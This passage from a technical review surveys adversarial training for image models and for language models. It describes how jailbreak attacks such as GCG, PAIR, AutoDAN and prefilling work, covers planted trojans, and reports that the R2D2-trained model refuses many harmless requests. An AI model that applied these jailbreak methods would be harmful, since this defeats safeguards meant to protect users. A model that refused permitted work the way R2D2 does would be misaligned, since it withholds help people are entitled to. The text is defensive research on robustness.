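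Much also depends on the stem, the part of a network that first processes the pixels. A vision transformer normally has a patch stem, which cuts the picture into separate squares of 16 × 16 pixels and converts each into a list of numbers in one step. ConvNeXt does the same with squares of 4 × 4. A convolutional stem instead shrinks the picture gradually. Each layer slides small filters over overlapping parts of the image, halves its width and height, and applies a normalisation and a non-linear function. Four such layers reduce a 224-pixel image to a 14 × 14 grid, the same grid that 16-pixel squares would give. ConvNeXt needs only two layers to match the grid from its 4-pixel squares.

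Singh and colleagues trained each architecture from random weights with both kinds of stem. The isotropic ConvNeXt cuts up the image like a transformer but processes the pieces with convolutions.

| Network | ℓ∞, patch → convolutional | ℓ2, patch → convolutional | ℓ1, patch → convolutional |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-T | 37.1% → 37.6% | 28.9% → 40.2% | 8.8% → 18.6% |
| Isotropic ConvNeXt-S | 31.7% → 33.5% | 20.8% → 40.0% | 4.0% → 23.8% |
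| ViT-S | 31.8% → 34.4% | 35.5% → 39.2% | 15.1% → 20.4% |

In ConvNeXt-T, the new stem increases the number of parameters by 0.1% and ℓ∞ accuracy by half a percentage point, but it more than doubles accuracy under ℓ1 attacks.

Singh and colleagues leave the reason open. One possibility is that ℓ∞ training doesn't select between filters that respond very differently to attacks in other norms. For example, one filter might put a weight of 1 on a single pixel value, and another a weight of 1/16 on each of sixteen values. An ℓ∞ attacker can move the output of either by at most ε, so ℓ∞ training doesn't push the model towards either one. But an ℓ1 attacker can put the whole perturbation on one value, and so can move the first filter's output sixteen times as far as the second's. An ℓ2 attacker can move it four times as far. A stem that blends overlapping neighbourhoods might happen to produce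 more spread-out filters.

Nobody has tested this explanation, and the experiments on stem design don't suggest a simple cause. In ConvNeXt-T, narrowing the first layer's filters from 7 pixels to 3 raised ℓ1 accuracy from 18.7% to 27.7% and lowered ℓ∞ accuracy by 1.4 points. In ViT-S, though, the stem with the best ℓ1 accuracy used filters 7 pixels wide. It reached 33.2%, compared with 16.5% for the patch stem, with nearly the same ℓ∞ accuracy (39.3% compared with 39.2%).

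### Changes to the training recipe

Starting adversarial training from a network already trained normally on ImageNet helped every architecture against ℓ∞ attacks, but its effect on unseen norms was inconsistent. For ConvNeXt-T with a patch stem, this pretraining raised accuracy by 4.5 points under ℓ∞, 13.5 under ℓ2 and 10.1 under ℓ1, which nearly erased the advantage of the convolutional stem. Heavy data augmentation then restored that advantage by raising ℓ2 accuracy 5.4 points with the convolutional stem and lowering it 4.3 points with the patch stem. For ViT-S with a patch stem, pretraining raised accuracy by 7.3 points under ℓ∞ but lowered it by 1.0 under ℓ2 and 2.5 under ℓ1.

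Longer training mostly helped against the ℓ∞ attack used in training. Training the patch-stem ViT-S for 300 epochs instead of 50 raised its ℓ∞ accuracy by 4.8 points, but its ℓ2 accuracy rose by only 0.2 points and its ℓ1 accuracy fell by 1.1. A large ConvNeXt with a convolutional stem gained 1.8 points under ℓ∞ between 50 and 250 epochs and lost about a point under each of the other norms.

This makes some size comparisons misleading. The main results of Singh and colleagues include small networks trained for 300 epochs and medium ones trained for 50. In these results, ℓ2 accuracy rises from 0.85 times ℓ∞ accuracy in the patch-stem ViT-S to 1.04 times in ViT-B, which has four times the parameters. About half of that rise disappears when both networks are trained for 50 epochs.

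### Unseen accuracy as a share of seen accuracy

For ConvNeXt and ViT, the table below uses only the 50-epoch results, all with pretraining and heavy augmentation. The other three families come from earlier teams, and Singh and colleagues attacked those networks in the same way. Arrows run from the smallest network in a family to the largest.

| Family | Parameters (millions) | ℓ∞ accuracy (%) | ℓ2 accuracy ÷ ℓ∞ accuracy | ℓ1 accuracy ÷ ℓ∞ accuracy |
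|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, normal and wide | 25 → 69 | 33.2 → 38.1 | 0.57 → 0.58 | 0.12 → 0.12 |
| XCiT (a transformer variant) | 26 → 46 → 104 | 41.8 → 45.2 → 47.6 | 1.11 → 1.06 → 1.04 | 0.54 → 0.50 → 0.50 |
| RobArch (a modified ResNet) | 26 → 104 | 44.1 → 48.9 | 0.90 → 0.81 | 0.35 → 0.30 |
| ConvNeXt, patch stem | 29 → 50 → 89 | 46.5 → 52.3 → 54.3 | 0.82 → 0.84 → 0.89 | 0.32 → 0.37 → 0.44 |
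| ConvNeXt, convolutional stem | 29 → 50 → 89 | 47.5 → 52.4 → 54.4 | 1.01 → 0.97 → 0.92 | 0.52 → 0.49 → 0.46 |
| ViT, patch stem | 22 → 39 → 87 | 39.2 → 47.2 → 50.0 | 0.95 → 1.04 → 1.04 | 0.41 → 0.62 → 0.66 |
| ViT, convolutional stem | 23 → 40 → 87 | 44.0 → 48.8 → 52.6 | 1.07 → 1.04 → 1.03 | 0.59 → 0.58 → 0.59 |

These ratios approximate relative transfer if undefended versions of the networks would score near zero, but Singh and colleagues did not test this. The ratios are useful for comparing networks but not norms, because a ratio above 1 only means that the ℓ2 attack is milder than the other attack.

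Larger networks are more robust to the training attack in all seven families, and in six of them they also score higher on both unseen norms. The share of robustness that carries over to the unseen norms rises with size in the two families with patch stems, falls in three, and barely changes in the other two.

The rises seem to occur because a poor stem holds back the small networks, rather than because size helps in general. The convolutional stem adds almost ten points under each unseen norm at the smallest ViT size, but at the largest it adds two points under ℓ2 and subtracts two under ℓ1. Once the small network has a good stem, enlarging it no longer increases the share. Other differences between sizes, such as the batch size, the source of the pretrained weights and an extra stem layer in the largest ConvNeXt, could shift a ratio by a few hundredths. Each entry is also from a single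 training run.

### AdvXL

*Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* took the same approach to a billion parameters and about a billion images. The method, AdvXL, makes this affordable by splitting training into two stages:

1. In a long pretraining stage, the network sees shrunken images and weak attacks. With images of 112 × 112 pixels instead of 224 × 224, it has a quarter as many patches to process, and PGD takes only one or two steps.
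2. In a short fine-tuning stage, it sees full-size images and three-step PGD.

On ImageNet, a ViT-B trained this way scored 52.5% under 20-step PGD. One trained on full-size images throughout scored 54.5% but needed four times as much compute. Without the second stage, the network trained on 112-pixel images scored only 39.3%.

Pictures from the web come with captions instead of class labels, so AdvXL uses CLIP's frozen text encoder to turn each caption into a vector. The attacker alters the image so that the image network's output no longer matches the caption's vector, and training teaches the network to match it despite the alteration.

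The largest model, ViT-g, has 1,013 million parameters. It trained first on 5.12 billion samples at 84 × 84 pixels, drawn from about 1.3 billion web images, then on 38.4 million samples at 224 pixels and 6.4 million at 336. Its ImageNet accuracy under AutoAttack was 71.0% for ℓ∞, 70.4% for ℓ2 and 46.7% for ℓ1. These scores were 11.4, 14.2 and 12.9 points higher than the best earlier ℓ∞-trained results in the paper's comparison. The paper presents the ℓ2 and ℓ1 gains as evidence that scale strengthens models against unseen attacks.

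Here are the same results as ratios, with a much smaller network from Singh and colleagues for comparison.

| Network | Parameters (millions) | Last image size in pixels | ℓ∞ | ℓ2 | ℓ1 | ℓ2 ÷ ℓ∞ | ℓ1 ÷ ℓ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B, patch stem | 87 | 224 | 50.0% | 52.1% | 33.1% | 1.04 | 0.66 |
| ConvNeXt-L, convolutional stem | 198 | 224 | 57.7% | 47.0% | 22.2% | 0.81 | 0.38 |
| The same ConvNeXt-L | 198 | 320 (test only) | 59.4% | 56.2% | 33.8% | 0.95 | 0.57 |
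| AdvXL ViT-H | about 632 | 336 | 69.8% | 69.8% | 46.0% | 1.00 | 0.66 |
| AdvXL ViT-g | 1,013 | 336 | 71.0% | 70.4% | 46.7% | 0.99 | 0.66 |

ViT-g is far more robust than ViT-B under all three attacks, but the share of its ℓ∞ accuracy that carries over to the other attacks is no larger. It has almost twelve times the parameters and was trained on far more data, yet its ℓ1 accuracy is still about two thirds of its ℓ∞ accuracy. AdvXL does keep a larger share than ConvNeXt-L, but they differ in architecture as well as scale.

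The two AdvXL models are the best test of size alone because they trained on the same data for the same number of samples. In *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*, moving from ViT-H to ViT-g adds 1.2 points of accuracy under ℓ∞ attacks, 0.6 under ℓ2 and 0.7 under ℓ1, and nothing on clean images. The test set has 5,000 images, so the ℓ2 gain is about 30 images. The difference in size is also smaller than the paper suggests. It lists ViT-H at 304 million parameters, but the weights file on UCSC-VLAA's *AdvXL-ViT-H14* page is 2.53 gigabytes, or about 632 million parameters at four bytes each.

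### Image resolution and unseen norms

The two ConvNeXt-L rows show the same network, without further training, tested at two image sizes. The larger image size added 1.7 points under ℓ∞ attacks, but 9.2 under ℓ2 and 11.6 under ℓ1.

One reason is that the ℓ2 and ℓ1 budgets stayed fixed while the number of pixels grew. A faint pattern across an image 336 pixels wide covers 2.25 times as many pixels as the same pattern across an image 224 pixels wide, so its ℓ2 norm is 1.5 times as large and its ℓ1 norm is 2.25 times as large. An attacker with a fixed ℓ2 or ℓ1 budget has to make the pattern fainter on the larger image, but an attacker with a fixed ℓ∞ budget does not.

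Singh and colleagues therefore raised the ℓ2 budget in proportion to image width when they varied resolution, and the gains in ℓ2 accuracy became marginal. They note that this also allows larger changes to individual pixels, which arguably makes the attacker too strong. AdvXL's models finished training at 336 pixels and were presumably tested at that size, with the ℓ2 and ℓ1 budgets still at 2 and 75. If so, their ℓ2 and ℓ1 scores are somewhat inflated relative to those of the 224-pixel ViT-B, and a corrected comparison would probably favour larger models even less.

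### Separating model size from data

AdvXL's headline results come from changing model, data and training length together, but smaller runs partly separate their effects. All the gains below are in accuracy under 20-step ℓ∞ PGD.

| Change | Gain in points |
|---|---|
| ViT-B to ViT-L, on ImageNet's usual 1.28 million images | 2.2 |
| ViT-L to ViT-H, on the same images | 0.2 |
| ViT-L, adding ImageNet-21K (13 million images), same number of training samples | 1.4 |
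| ViT-L on ImageNet-21K, three times as many samples | 2.2 |
| ViT-L to ViT-H, on ImageNet-21K with the longer schedule | 2.2 |
| ViT-L, from ImageNet-21K to 400 million web images, with over three times the samples | 3.9 |

Without any change in size, more data and longer training took ViT-L from 54.7% to 62.2%. Going from ViT-B to ViT-H on the original images gave only 2.4 points. But the move from ViT-L to ViT-H was worth much more with the larger dataset, so size and data seem to depend on each other. (ViT-H also used smaller patches and stronger attacks in pretraining, so even these rows don't isolate size perfectly.)

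Work on CIFAR-10 reached a similar conclusion about the training attack. *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness* (Debenedetti, Wan and colleagues, 2023) found that extra computation improves adversarial training less than it improves ordinary training. The scaling laws in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* indicate that the previous record holder, with 267 million parameters, was too large for its training budget. A network with 79 million parameters beat it by about a point with the same computation. The study's best network reached 73.71% accuracy under AutoAttack after training on 500 million samples.

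These runs cannot separate the effects of model size and data on robustness to unseen attacks, because the AdvXL ablations use only ℓ∞ PGD. Singh and colleagues and the AdvXL team also did not test attacks outside the ℓp norms, such as warping, recolouring or snow. Networks trained on ℓ∞ attacks have done much worse on warping than on other pixel attacks, so high ℓ2 accuracy at a billion parameters is weak evidence of robustness to attacks outside the ℓp norms.

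### Robust encoders in vision-language models

Vision-language models answer questions about pictures, and an attacker who alters a picture can change the answer. Researchers often test such attacks on LLaVA, an open model that feeds the picture through a vision encoder and passes the output to a language model. The usual defence is to adversarially fine-tune the encoder, normally CLIP's, briefly on ImageNet. FARE and Sim-CLIP are two versions of this.

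In *Robust-LLaVA*, Malik, Shamshad and colleagues (2025) replaced CLIP's encoder with the two AdvXL models and then trained LLaVA to use them. The table shows the quality of captions for everyday photographs from the COCO dataset, measured by CIDEr, which scores agreement with human-written captions. The defended encoders were trained at 4/255, so the 8/255 attack exceeds their training budget. This comparison includes an undefended baseline, which allows a proper calculation of relative transfer from the smaller budget to the larger.

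| Vision encoder | Clean images | ℓ∞ at 4/255 | ℓ∞ at 8/255 | Relative transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, undefended | 126.5 | 3.6 | 2.4 | n/a |
| Sim-CLIP | 106.8 | 34.6 | 15.0 | 0.40 |
| FARE | 117.3 | 35.1 | 18.0 | 0.49 |
| AdvXL ViT-H | 108.4 | 73.6 | 43.9 | 0.59 |
| AdvXL ViT-g | 110.4 | 76.6 | 47.1 | 0.61 |

Under attack, AdvXL's encoders score more than twice as high as the fine-tuned encoders, and they also keep a larger share of their score at the bigger attack budget. Size is unlikely to be the main reason, because FARE used two epochs of adversarial training on ImageNet, while AdvXL's models were trained on billions of samples. From ViT-H to the larger ViT-g, relative transfer rises slightly on COCO but falls from 0.64 to 0.60 on Flickr30k, another set of captioned photographs.

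Wang, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Double Visual Defense*, trained a CLIP model, ΔCLIP, adversarially from the start on web images. Its results on other datasets test whether robustness carries over to new kinds of image. On Stanford Cars, where the task is to name a car's model, ΔCLIP scored 91.7% on clean images and 88.0% under an ℓ∞ attack of 4/255. FARE, whose adversarial training used only ImageNet images, fell from 63.8% to 12.7%. But on EuroSAT, a set of satellite images, ΔCLIP scored only 5.0% under attack, compared with 11.1% for FARE.

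The same team then adversarially trained the whole of LLaVA with ΔCLIP inside it, at budgets up to 8/255, and attacked it at 16/255 to make it output an exact sentence, such as advice to sell one's stocks. The attack succeeded in 2 of 60 attempts (3.3%), compared with 65.0% for LLaVA with FARE and 26.7% with TeCoA, another fine-tuned encoder. A model can score well on this test by ignoring the picture, and Wang and colleagues suspect that TeCoA partly does this. At 16/255, some altered pictures contained visible fragments of the target sentence, so the attack partly consisted of writing the text onto the picture. ΔCLIP exists in only one size, so these results don't measure the effect of model size.

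There is less evidence on robustness to anything other than bounded pixel changes. Malik and colleagues report an improvement of more than 10% against jailbreak attacks on LLaVA and better resistance to common image corruptions. *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026) also tests corruptions, in addition to ℓ∞ attacks. But *Beyond Standard Benchmarks* (2026), which tests natural variation in classification, segmentation and question answering, finds that robust versions of CLIP do worse than ordinary CLIP in most cases.

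Part of that loss may come from the short fine-tuning. Wang and colleagues tested the models on ImageNet-A, a set of unaltered photographs that are hard to classify. CLIP scored 70.8% before fine-tuning with FARE and 23.7% afterwards, while ΔCLIP, which was adversarially trained on more varied pictures, scored 46.1%. On sketches, ΔCLIP scored 68.3%, above ordinary CLIP's 59.6%. Using more varied pictures in adversarial training therefore avoids some of the damage.

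## Language models trained on one kind of jailbreak and tested on others

An image classifier has one right answer for each picture, but a chatbot can refuse a harmful request, or comply with it, in many ways. Adversarial training on text therefore needs a stand-in for the correct label, and testing needs a judge that can read the replies.

### Training a model to refuse

In most methods, each training example consists of a harmful request x, a refusal r and a harmful reply t that the attacker wants. The attack alters the request to x′ so as to make t as likely as possible. The developer then adjusts the model's weights w to reduce a loss such as

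$$L=-\log p_w(r\mid x')\;-\;\log\big(1-p_w(t\mid x')\big)\;+\;L_{\text{help}}$$

The first term rewards the refusal and the second penalises the harmful reply. L_help is the ordinary training loss on harmless conversations. Without it, a model could reduce the first two terms by refusing everything, which would give it an attack success rate of 0% but make it useless. A low success rate therefore means little unless the developer also measures over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests.

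*HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024) contains 510 harmful requests and uses a language model fine-tuned to judge the replies. An attack succeeds if the attacked model clearly tried to do what the request asked, even if the result wouldn't work, so the success rate measures compliance separately from ability. The benchmark fixes the length of replies at 512 tokens, because changing it could shift success rates by up to 30% under older phrase-matching rules.

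Most of the attacks in these studies belong to two groups. GCG and its relatives add an optimised string of tokens that usually looks like gibberish. PAIR, TAP and AutoDAN produce readable prompts. PAIR and TAP use a second language model to reword the request, while AutoDAN evolves prompts with a genetic algorithm. A third group of attacks spreads the request over several turns of conversation, but none of the adversarial training experiments below tested these.

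### R2D2

Robust Refusal Dynamic Defense (R2D2), the method of Mazeika and colleagues, trains only on GCG. Making one GCG string for a model with 7 billion parameters takes about 20 minutes, which is far too slow to repeat from scratch at every training step. R2D2 therefore keeps a pool of 180 attacked requests and goes on improving them as the model changes:

1. It draws eight requests from the pool and runs five GCG steps on each against the current model.
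2. It updates the model with the loss above.
3. After every 50 updates, it resets a fifth of the pool to keep the strings varied.

The team started with Mistral 7B, a base model without chat training, and trained it for 500 updates, which took 16 hours on eight graphics cards. They compared the result with Zephyr 7B, a chatbot built from the same base model.

GCG succeeded 69.5% of the time against Zephyr and 5.5% against R2D2. This protection carried over almost completely to six related attacks that also use optimised strings, which succeeded about 60% of the time against Zephyr and at most 5.5% against R2D2. It carried over much less to attacks that reword the prompt. PAIR's success rate fell only from 58.8% to 48.0%, and TAP's from 66.5% to 60.8%, so relative transfer from GCG is 0.17 for PAIR and 0.09 for TAP.

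Some readable attacks became much less successful. AutoDAN's success rate fell from 75.0% on Zephyr to 17.0% on R2D2, and the rate for a collection of jailbreaks written by people fell from 66.0% to 13.6%. But Zephyr's developers had not trained it to avoid harmful replies. Without any attack, Zephyr complied with about 66% of the requests and R2D2 with 14%. Much of the improvement may therefore come from learning to refuse harmful requests, which ordinary safety training also teaches. The comparison can't separate that effect from the effect of training on GCG strings, because the two models differ in more than their exposure to those strings.

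R2D2's robustness also depended on the kind of request. GCG never succeeded on short, self-contained requests. On requests that came with background text, it succeeded 21% of the time, and R2D2 complied with 48% of these requests when no attack was used.

### What R2D2 refuses

Mazeika and colleagues checked R2D2's usefulness with MT-Bench, a graded test of conversation, where it scored 6.0 and a comparable Mistral chatbot scored 6.5. A later test showed a much larger loss of usefulness. Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, wrote 40 harmless requests with the same grammar as the harmful ones in HarmBench, most of which are commands. R2D2 answered 42.5% of the harmless requests, and Zephyr answered all of them. For example, R2D2 would refuse a command to tell a story but tell one when asked politely.

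This suggests that R2D2 had partly learned to refuse a style of sentence. If so, harmful requests in another style should succeed more often. Xhonneux and colleagues reworded HarmBench requests politely, and 12.5% succeeded against R2D2 and 52.5% against Zephyr. So R2D2 still refused most polite harmful requests, although the researchers noticed that their judge had labeled some harmful replies safe.

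Standard benchmarks can miss over-refusal because they are often run without the chat template, the formatting that marks which text comes from the user. R2D2 learned during training to associate that formatting with refusal. When Xhonneux and colleagues added the template to 5,700 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a test of general knowledge, R2D2 refused 308 of them and Zephyr refused none.

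Training on GCG does not always cause severe over-refusal. In *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024) applied R2D2 to Llama-2-7B-chat, which already had safety training. Afterward, the model complied with 93.8% of harmless requests, down from 97.6%. Xhonneux and colleagues also wrote their harmless requests in the style of harmful ones, but they checked for refusals by hand, whereas Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues detected them by matching phrases.

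### Attacks on token embeddings

A language model first turns each token into a list of numbers called an embedding. Xhonneux and colleagues attack these numbers directly, which avoids the slow search through tokens. For a request with tokens v₁ to vₙ and embeddings E(v), the attacked input is

$$E(v_1)+\delta_1,\;\dots,\;E(v_n)+\delta_n,\qquad \lVert\delta_i\rVert_2\le\epsilon$$

For models with 7 billion parameters, ε was 5% to 7.5% of the average size of an embedding. The altered embeddings usually don't match any real token, so nobody could type this attack into a chatbot. It is only useful for training, so every text attack is one the model did not see in training.

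The attack takes ten gradient steps, like PGD on images. Each training example needs 20 passes through the network, compared with 2,570 for R2D2's GCG. One version of the method, CAT, uses a loss much like R2D2's, with limits that stop either of the first two terms from dominating. The other, CAPO, uses no harmless conversations. It compares the model with its original version, whose probabilities are p₀:

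$$L_{\text{CAPO}}=\left(\log\frac{p_w(r\mid x')}{p_0(r\mid x)}-\log\frac{p_w(t\mid x')}{p_0(t\mid x)}-\frac{1}{2\beta}\right)^2$$

With β = 0.25, the loss is lowest when the attacked model favours the refusal over the harmful reply about 7.4 times as strongly as the original model did without an attack. A stronger preference raises the loss, which discourages the model from learning to refuse everything.

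Xhonneux and colleagues estimate that R2D2 takes 299 times as many passes through the network in total as CAPO, and about 700 times as many as CAT. They assume that R2D2 trains for 2,000 updates, four times the number in the HarmBench paper, so these ratios are probably too high.

### Training attack against test attack

The table gives attack success rates before and after training, in percent. "Examples" means a prompt filled with examples of a chatbot complying. The last column is the share of harmless requests the model answers. Only rows from the same team are comparable.

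| Training attack | Model | Tested by | GCG | AutoDAN | PAIR | Examples | Harmless answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG (R2D2) | Zephyr 7B* | Mazeika and colleagues | 69.5 → 5.5 | 75.0 → 17.0 | 58.8 → 48.0 | n/a | n/a |
| GCG (R2D2) | Zephyr 7B* | Xhonneux and colleagues | 75 → 0 | 60 → 0 | 87.5 → 60 | 97.5 → 42.5 | 100 → 42.5 |
| Embeddings (CAT) | Zephyr 7B | Xhonneux and colleagues | 75 → 5 | 60 → 0 | 87.5 → 10 | 97.5 → 0 | 100 → 99 |
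| Embeddings (CAT) | Mistral 7B | Xhonneux and colleagues | 87.5 → 17.5 | 65 → 0 | 90 → 77.5 | 100 → 0 | 100 → 100 |
| Embeddings (CAT) | Llama-2 7B | Xhonneux and colleagues | 42.5 → 5 | 10 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 97.5 → 95 |
| Embeddings (CAT) | Phi-3-mini 3.8B | Xhonneux and colleagues | 25 → 5 | 12.5 → 2.5 | 40 → 40 | 85 → 0 | 97.5 → 65 |
| Embeddings (CAPO) | Phi-3-mini 3.8B | Xhonneux and colleagues | 25 → 0 | 12.5 → 0 | 40 → 0 | 85 → 17.5 | 97.5 → 90 |
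| Embeddings (CAT) | Gemma 2B | Xhonneux and colleagues | 70 → 5 | 12.5 → 5 | 27.5 → 15 | 42 → 0 | 100 → 100 |
| Embeddings (CAPO) | Gemma 2B | Xhonneux and colleagues | 70 → 17.5 | 12.5 → 5 | 27.5 → 12.5 | 42 → 0 | 100 → 100 |
| Embeddings and internal activations | Llama-3 8B | Sheshadri and colleagues | 19.7 → 0.9 | n/a | 8.9 → 3.3 | 16.5 → 0.0 | 100 → 99.8 |

*The "before" model is Zephyr, although R2D2 started from Mistral's base model.

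Xhonneux and colleagues tested only 40 harmful requests, so each request changes the success rate by 2.5 percentage points. Their paper is also inconsistent in places. PAIR's success rate against R2D2 is 40% in the text but 60% in the table. The same table labels the Zephyr model as CAPO, but the rest of the paper treats it as CAT.

Training on embedding attacks can protect against text attacks. It made GCG and AutoDAN less successful against every model. PAIR is again a partial exception, since CAT cut its success rate by 77.5 points on Zephyr, but by only 12.5 on Mistral and not at all on Phi-3-mini.

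The contrast between Zephyr and Mistral is puzzling, because both chatbots come from the same base model and GCG's success rate fell by 70 points on each. Over-refusal may partly explain it. With the chat template, the CAT version of Zephyr refused 217 of the 5,700 MMLU questions, and the CAT version of Mistral refused 20. Zephyr was also trained with a larger ε. On Phi-3-mini, however, CAPO blocked every PAIR attempt while answering more harmless requests than CAT, so robustness to rewording doesn't always bring more over-refusal.

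Two control experiments help explain the gains. When Xhonneux and colleagues trained Gemma and Phi-3-mini with the CAPO loss but no attacks, GCG's success rate changed by only one request out of 40, so the attacks were necessary for the gains. When they trained Gemma with one attack step instead of ten, GCG's success rate fell by 62.5 points, with no sign of the collapse that single-step training can cause in image classifiers. They didn't test the single-step model against the other attacks.

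They also report a correlation of 0.99 between a model's loss under embedding attacks and its loss under GCG, and propose testing with embedding attacks instead of GCG because they take less compute. The correlation's p-value of 0.0075 implies a sample of only four models. PAIR's results are also a reason for caution, because a model can resist embedding attacks and GCG but still comply with a reworded prompt.

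### Attacks on internal activations

Latent adversarial training attacks a language model's internal activations, the lists of numbers that each layer produces for every token in a request. If h is the layers up to some point and g is the layers after it, the attacker adds a limited change δ to h's output for a request x, and the model trains on g(h(x) + δ).

Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, argue that training a model against attacks on its activations can fix failures even when nobody has found an input that triggers them. The space of possible prompts is enormous, but activations represent a prompt in a more compressed and abstract form. An attack on the activations may therefore set off the same harmful mechanisms as a future jailbreak.

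Their attack is untargeted, which means that it looks for any change that makes the desired answer less likely. Sheshadri and colleagues use a targeted version, which steers the model towards a specific harmful reply t:

$$\delta^{*}=\arg\min_{\lVert\delta\rVert_2\le\epsilon}L\big(g(h(x)+\delta),\,t\big)$$

They attack four layers at once, each with its own limit on perturbation size (ε), and combine this with embedding attacks and ordinary refusal training. On Llama-2-7B-chat, attacks had the lowest average success rate against this combination. It needed 700 times fewer passes through the network than R2D2, but only about 36 times fewer GPU hours.

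On Llama-3-8B, they also tested a version with refusal training alone, which helps to show how much the attacks contributed. (A prefilling attack writes the beginning of the model's reply for it.)

| Llama-3-8B | PAIR | Prefilling | AutoPrompt | GCG | Many examples plus GCG | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 8.9% | 48.8% | 15.1% | 19.7% | 16.5% | 63.8% |
| Refusal training | 14.3% | 13.5% | 1.0% | 3.9% | 3.3% | 63.9% |
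| With embedding and internal attacks | 3.3% | 6.8% | 0.0% | 0.9% | 0.0% | 61.3% |

Refusal training alone accounts for at least 80% of the improvement on every attack except PAIR, which became more successful. Adding the attacks to training cut PAIR's success rate from 14.3% to 3.3%, so adversarial training helped most against reworded prompts here, whereas R2D2 showed the reverse pattern. These rates come from an automated judge, and Sheshadri and colleagues estimate that in some cases most of the replies it marked as successful jailbreaks were false alarms.

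The large effect of refusal training seems to conflict with the control experiment on Gemma and Phi-3-mini, where training without attacks had no effect. The two teams used different data, losses and models, so either result may hold only for its own setup.

### Do internal attacks cover jailbreaks that nobody has written?

*Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal* (2025) says that experiments by Casper and colleagues showed better robustness to "unforeseen failure modes, such as novel attacks and trojans". A trojan is a hidden trigger, planted in the training data, that makes a model misbehave. But Casper and colleagues did not test jailbreaks, and their results vary widely by task.

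Their best result came from fine-tuning a ResNet-50 image classifier, which they tested on 18 attacks from the study by Kaufmann and colleagues. They measured the area under the curve of the best trade-offs between clean and robust accuracy. Training against internal attacks improved this area 68% more than training against pixel attacks did. But the pixel-trained baseline was weak, since most of its saved versions were less robust to the unseen attacks than the network was before fine-tuning. On a text classifier facing adversarial examples written by people, the advantage over training against embedding attacks was only 1.1%.

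Results on trojans were inconsistent. Casper and colleagues planted the same eight trojans in Llama-2-7B-chat in two experiments with different datasets. Training against internal attacks removed the trojans better than training against embedding attacks in one experiment and worse in the other. In some settings, both methods entrenched a trojan further.

Sheshadri and colleagues had more success with their targeted version. They took five language models with planted triggers and trained them to prefer harmless replies, without using the triggers. For one trigger, the replies' harmlessness score, assigned by a scoring model, was −8.7 after ordinary preference training and 2.7 when training included internal attacks. Adding these attacks improved the scores for all five models. This is evidence of protection against inputs absent from training, although the developers knew roughly what kind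 of harmful reply to prevent.

That knowledge appears to matter. Sheshadri and colleagues found that training against untargeted attacks, which don't use it, gave comparable protection against some jailbreaks and much worse protection against others. They also found their Llama-3 model relatively difficult to break by hand, but still succeeded with reworded requests. The claim therefore holds in a limited form, since training against internal attacks can protect against some prompts that nobody wrote out in advance and that lead to a known type of harm, but not all.

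We should also expect gaps because suffix attacks and rewordings both lie outside the perturbation set used in training. Llama models process text from left to right, so a suffix doesn't change the activations at the tokens before it. Training that alters the activations of the original request therefore never exactly reproduces a suffix attack. A rewording has different tokens, and often a different number of them, so it isn't a small change to the original activations.

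*Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (2026) partly explains why protection carries over anyway. It proves, for a simplified transformer much like the one in Fu and colleagues' proof about suffix lengths, that a larger embedding budget in training lowers the bound on error under attacks on the input. That transformer is also never given harmful requests to refuse, so the proof doesn't show which jailbreaks a chatbot will resist. The paper also adds a regulariser based on the theory and tests it on six language models against six jailbreak attacks.

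### Mixing text attacks with continuous ones

*Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* (2026) reports that developers moved to embedding attacks because searching through tokens takes a lot of compute. But PAIR's results against Mistral and Phi-3-mini suggest that training on small changes to embeddings can leave models largely unprotected against reworded prompts.

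*MixAT* (2025) distinguishes rewordings of the whole request, optimised strings of tokens and bounded changes to embeddings. It adds some discrete text attacks to continuous training. According to *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* (2026), training this way takes about as long as CAT or CAPO. The text attacks can produce prompts far from the original wording, and the continuous attacks can then search near those prompts with little compute. If the mixture includes rewordings, PAIR is no longer fully unseen, so a low success rate for PAIR would be weaker evidence that protection carries over than it would be after training on GCG alone.

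Recent defences that train on several kinds of jailbreak still have uneven results. *JPU* (Wang, Jian and colleagues, 2026) uses five jailbreak methods to find the internal connections that successful attacks rely on, then retrains those connections towards refusal. On Llama-2-7B, it cut GCG's success rate from 11.5% to 0.6%, and the success rate of a collection of 70,000 prompts from six jailbreak methods from 21.2% to 4.4%. On Llama-3-8B, it cut GCG's rate from 9.0% to 1.0%, but the collection's only from 16.4% to 12.2%.

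## Adversarially trained language models compared across sizes

Nearly all the chatbots in those experiments had between 2 and 8 billion parameters, and they came from different developers, so comparing them shows little about the effect of size. A cleaner test is to train many sizes of one model family in the same way. Howe and colleagues did this for text classifiers. They released the study in 2024 as *Effects of Scale on Language Model Robustness* and a version with more models and attacks in 2025 as *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*.

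### Models and tasks

Most of the experiments use Pythia, a family of open language models that were all trained on the same text with the same procedure, so size is the main difference between them. Howe and colleagues replaced each model's last layer, which normally predicts the next token, with one that assigns one of two labels. The resulting classifiers range from 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters. They built a second set from Qwen2.5, a newer family, with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters.

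The models perform six tasks. In Spam they decide whether an email is spam, and in IMDB whether a film review is positive. In Helpful and Harmless they are given two conversations with a chatbot and choose the one in which the chatbot was more helpful or more harmless. In PasswordMatch they decide whether two strings are the same, and in WordLength which of two words is longer. The tests of unseen attacks mainly use Spam, IMDB and Harmless.

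Attack success rates leave out texts that the model misclassified before the attack, so larger models' higher accuracy on clean text does not improve their scores here.

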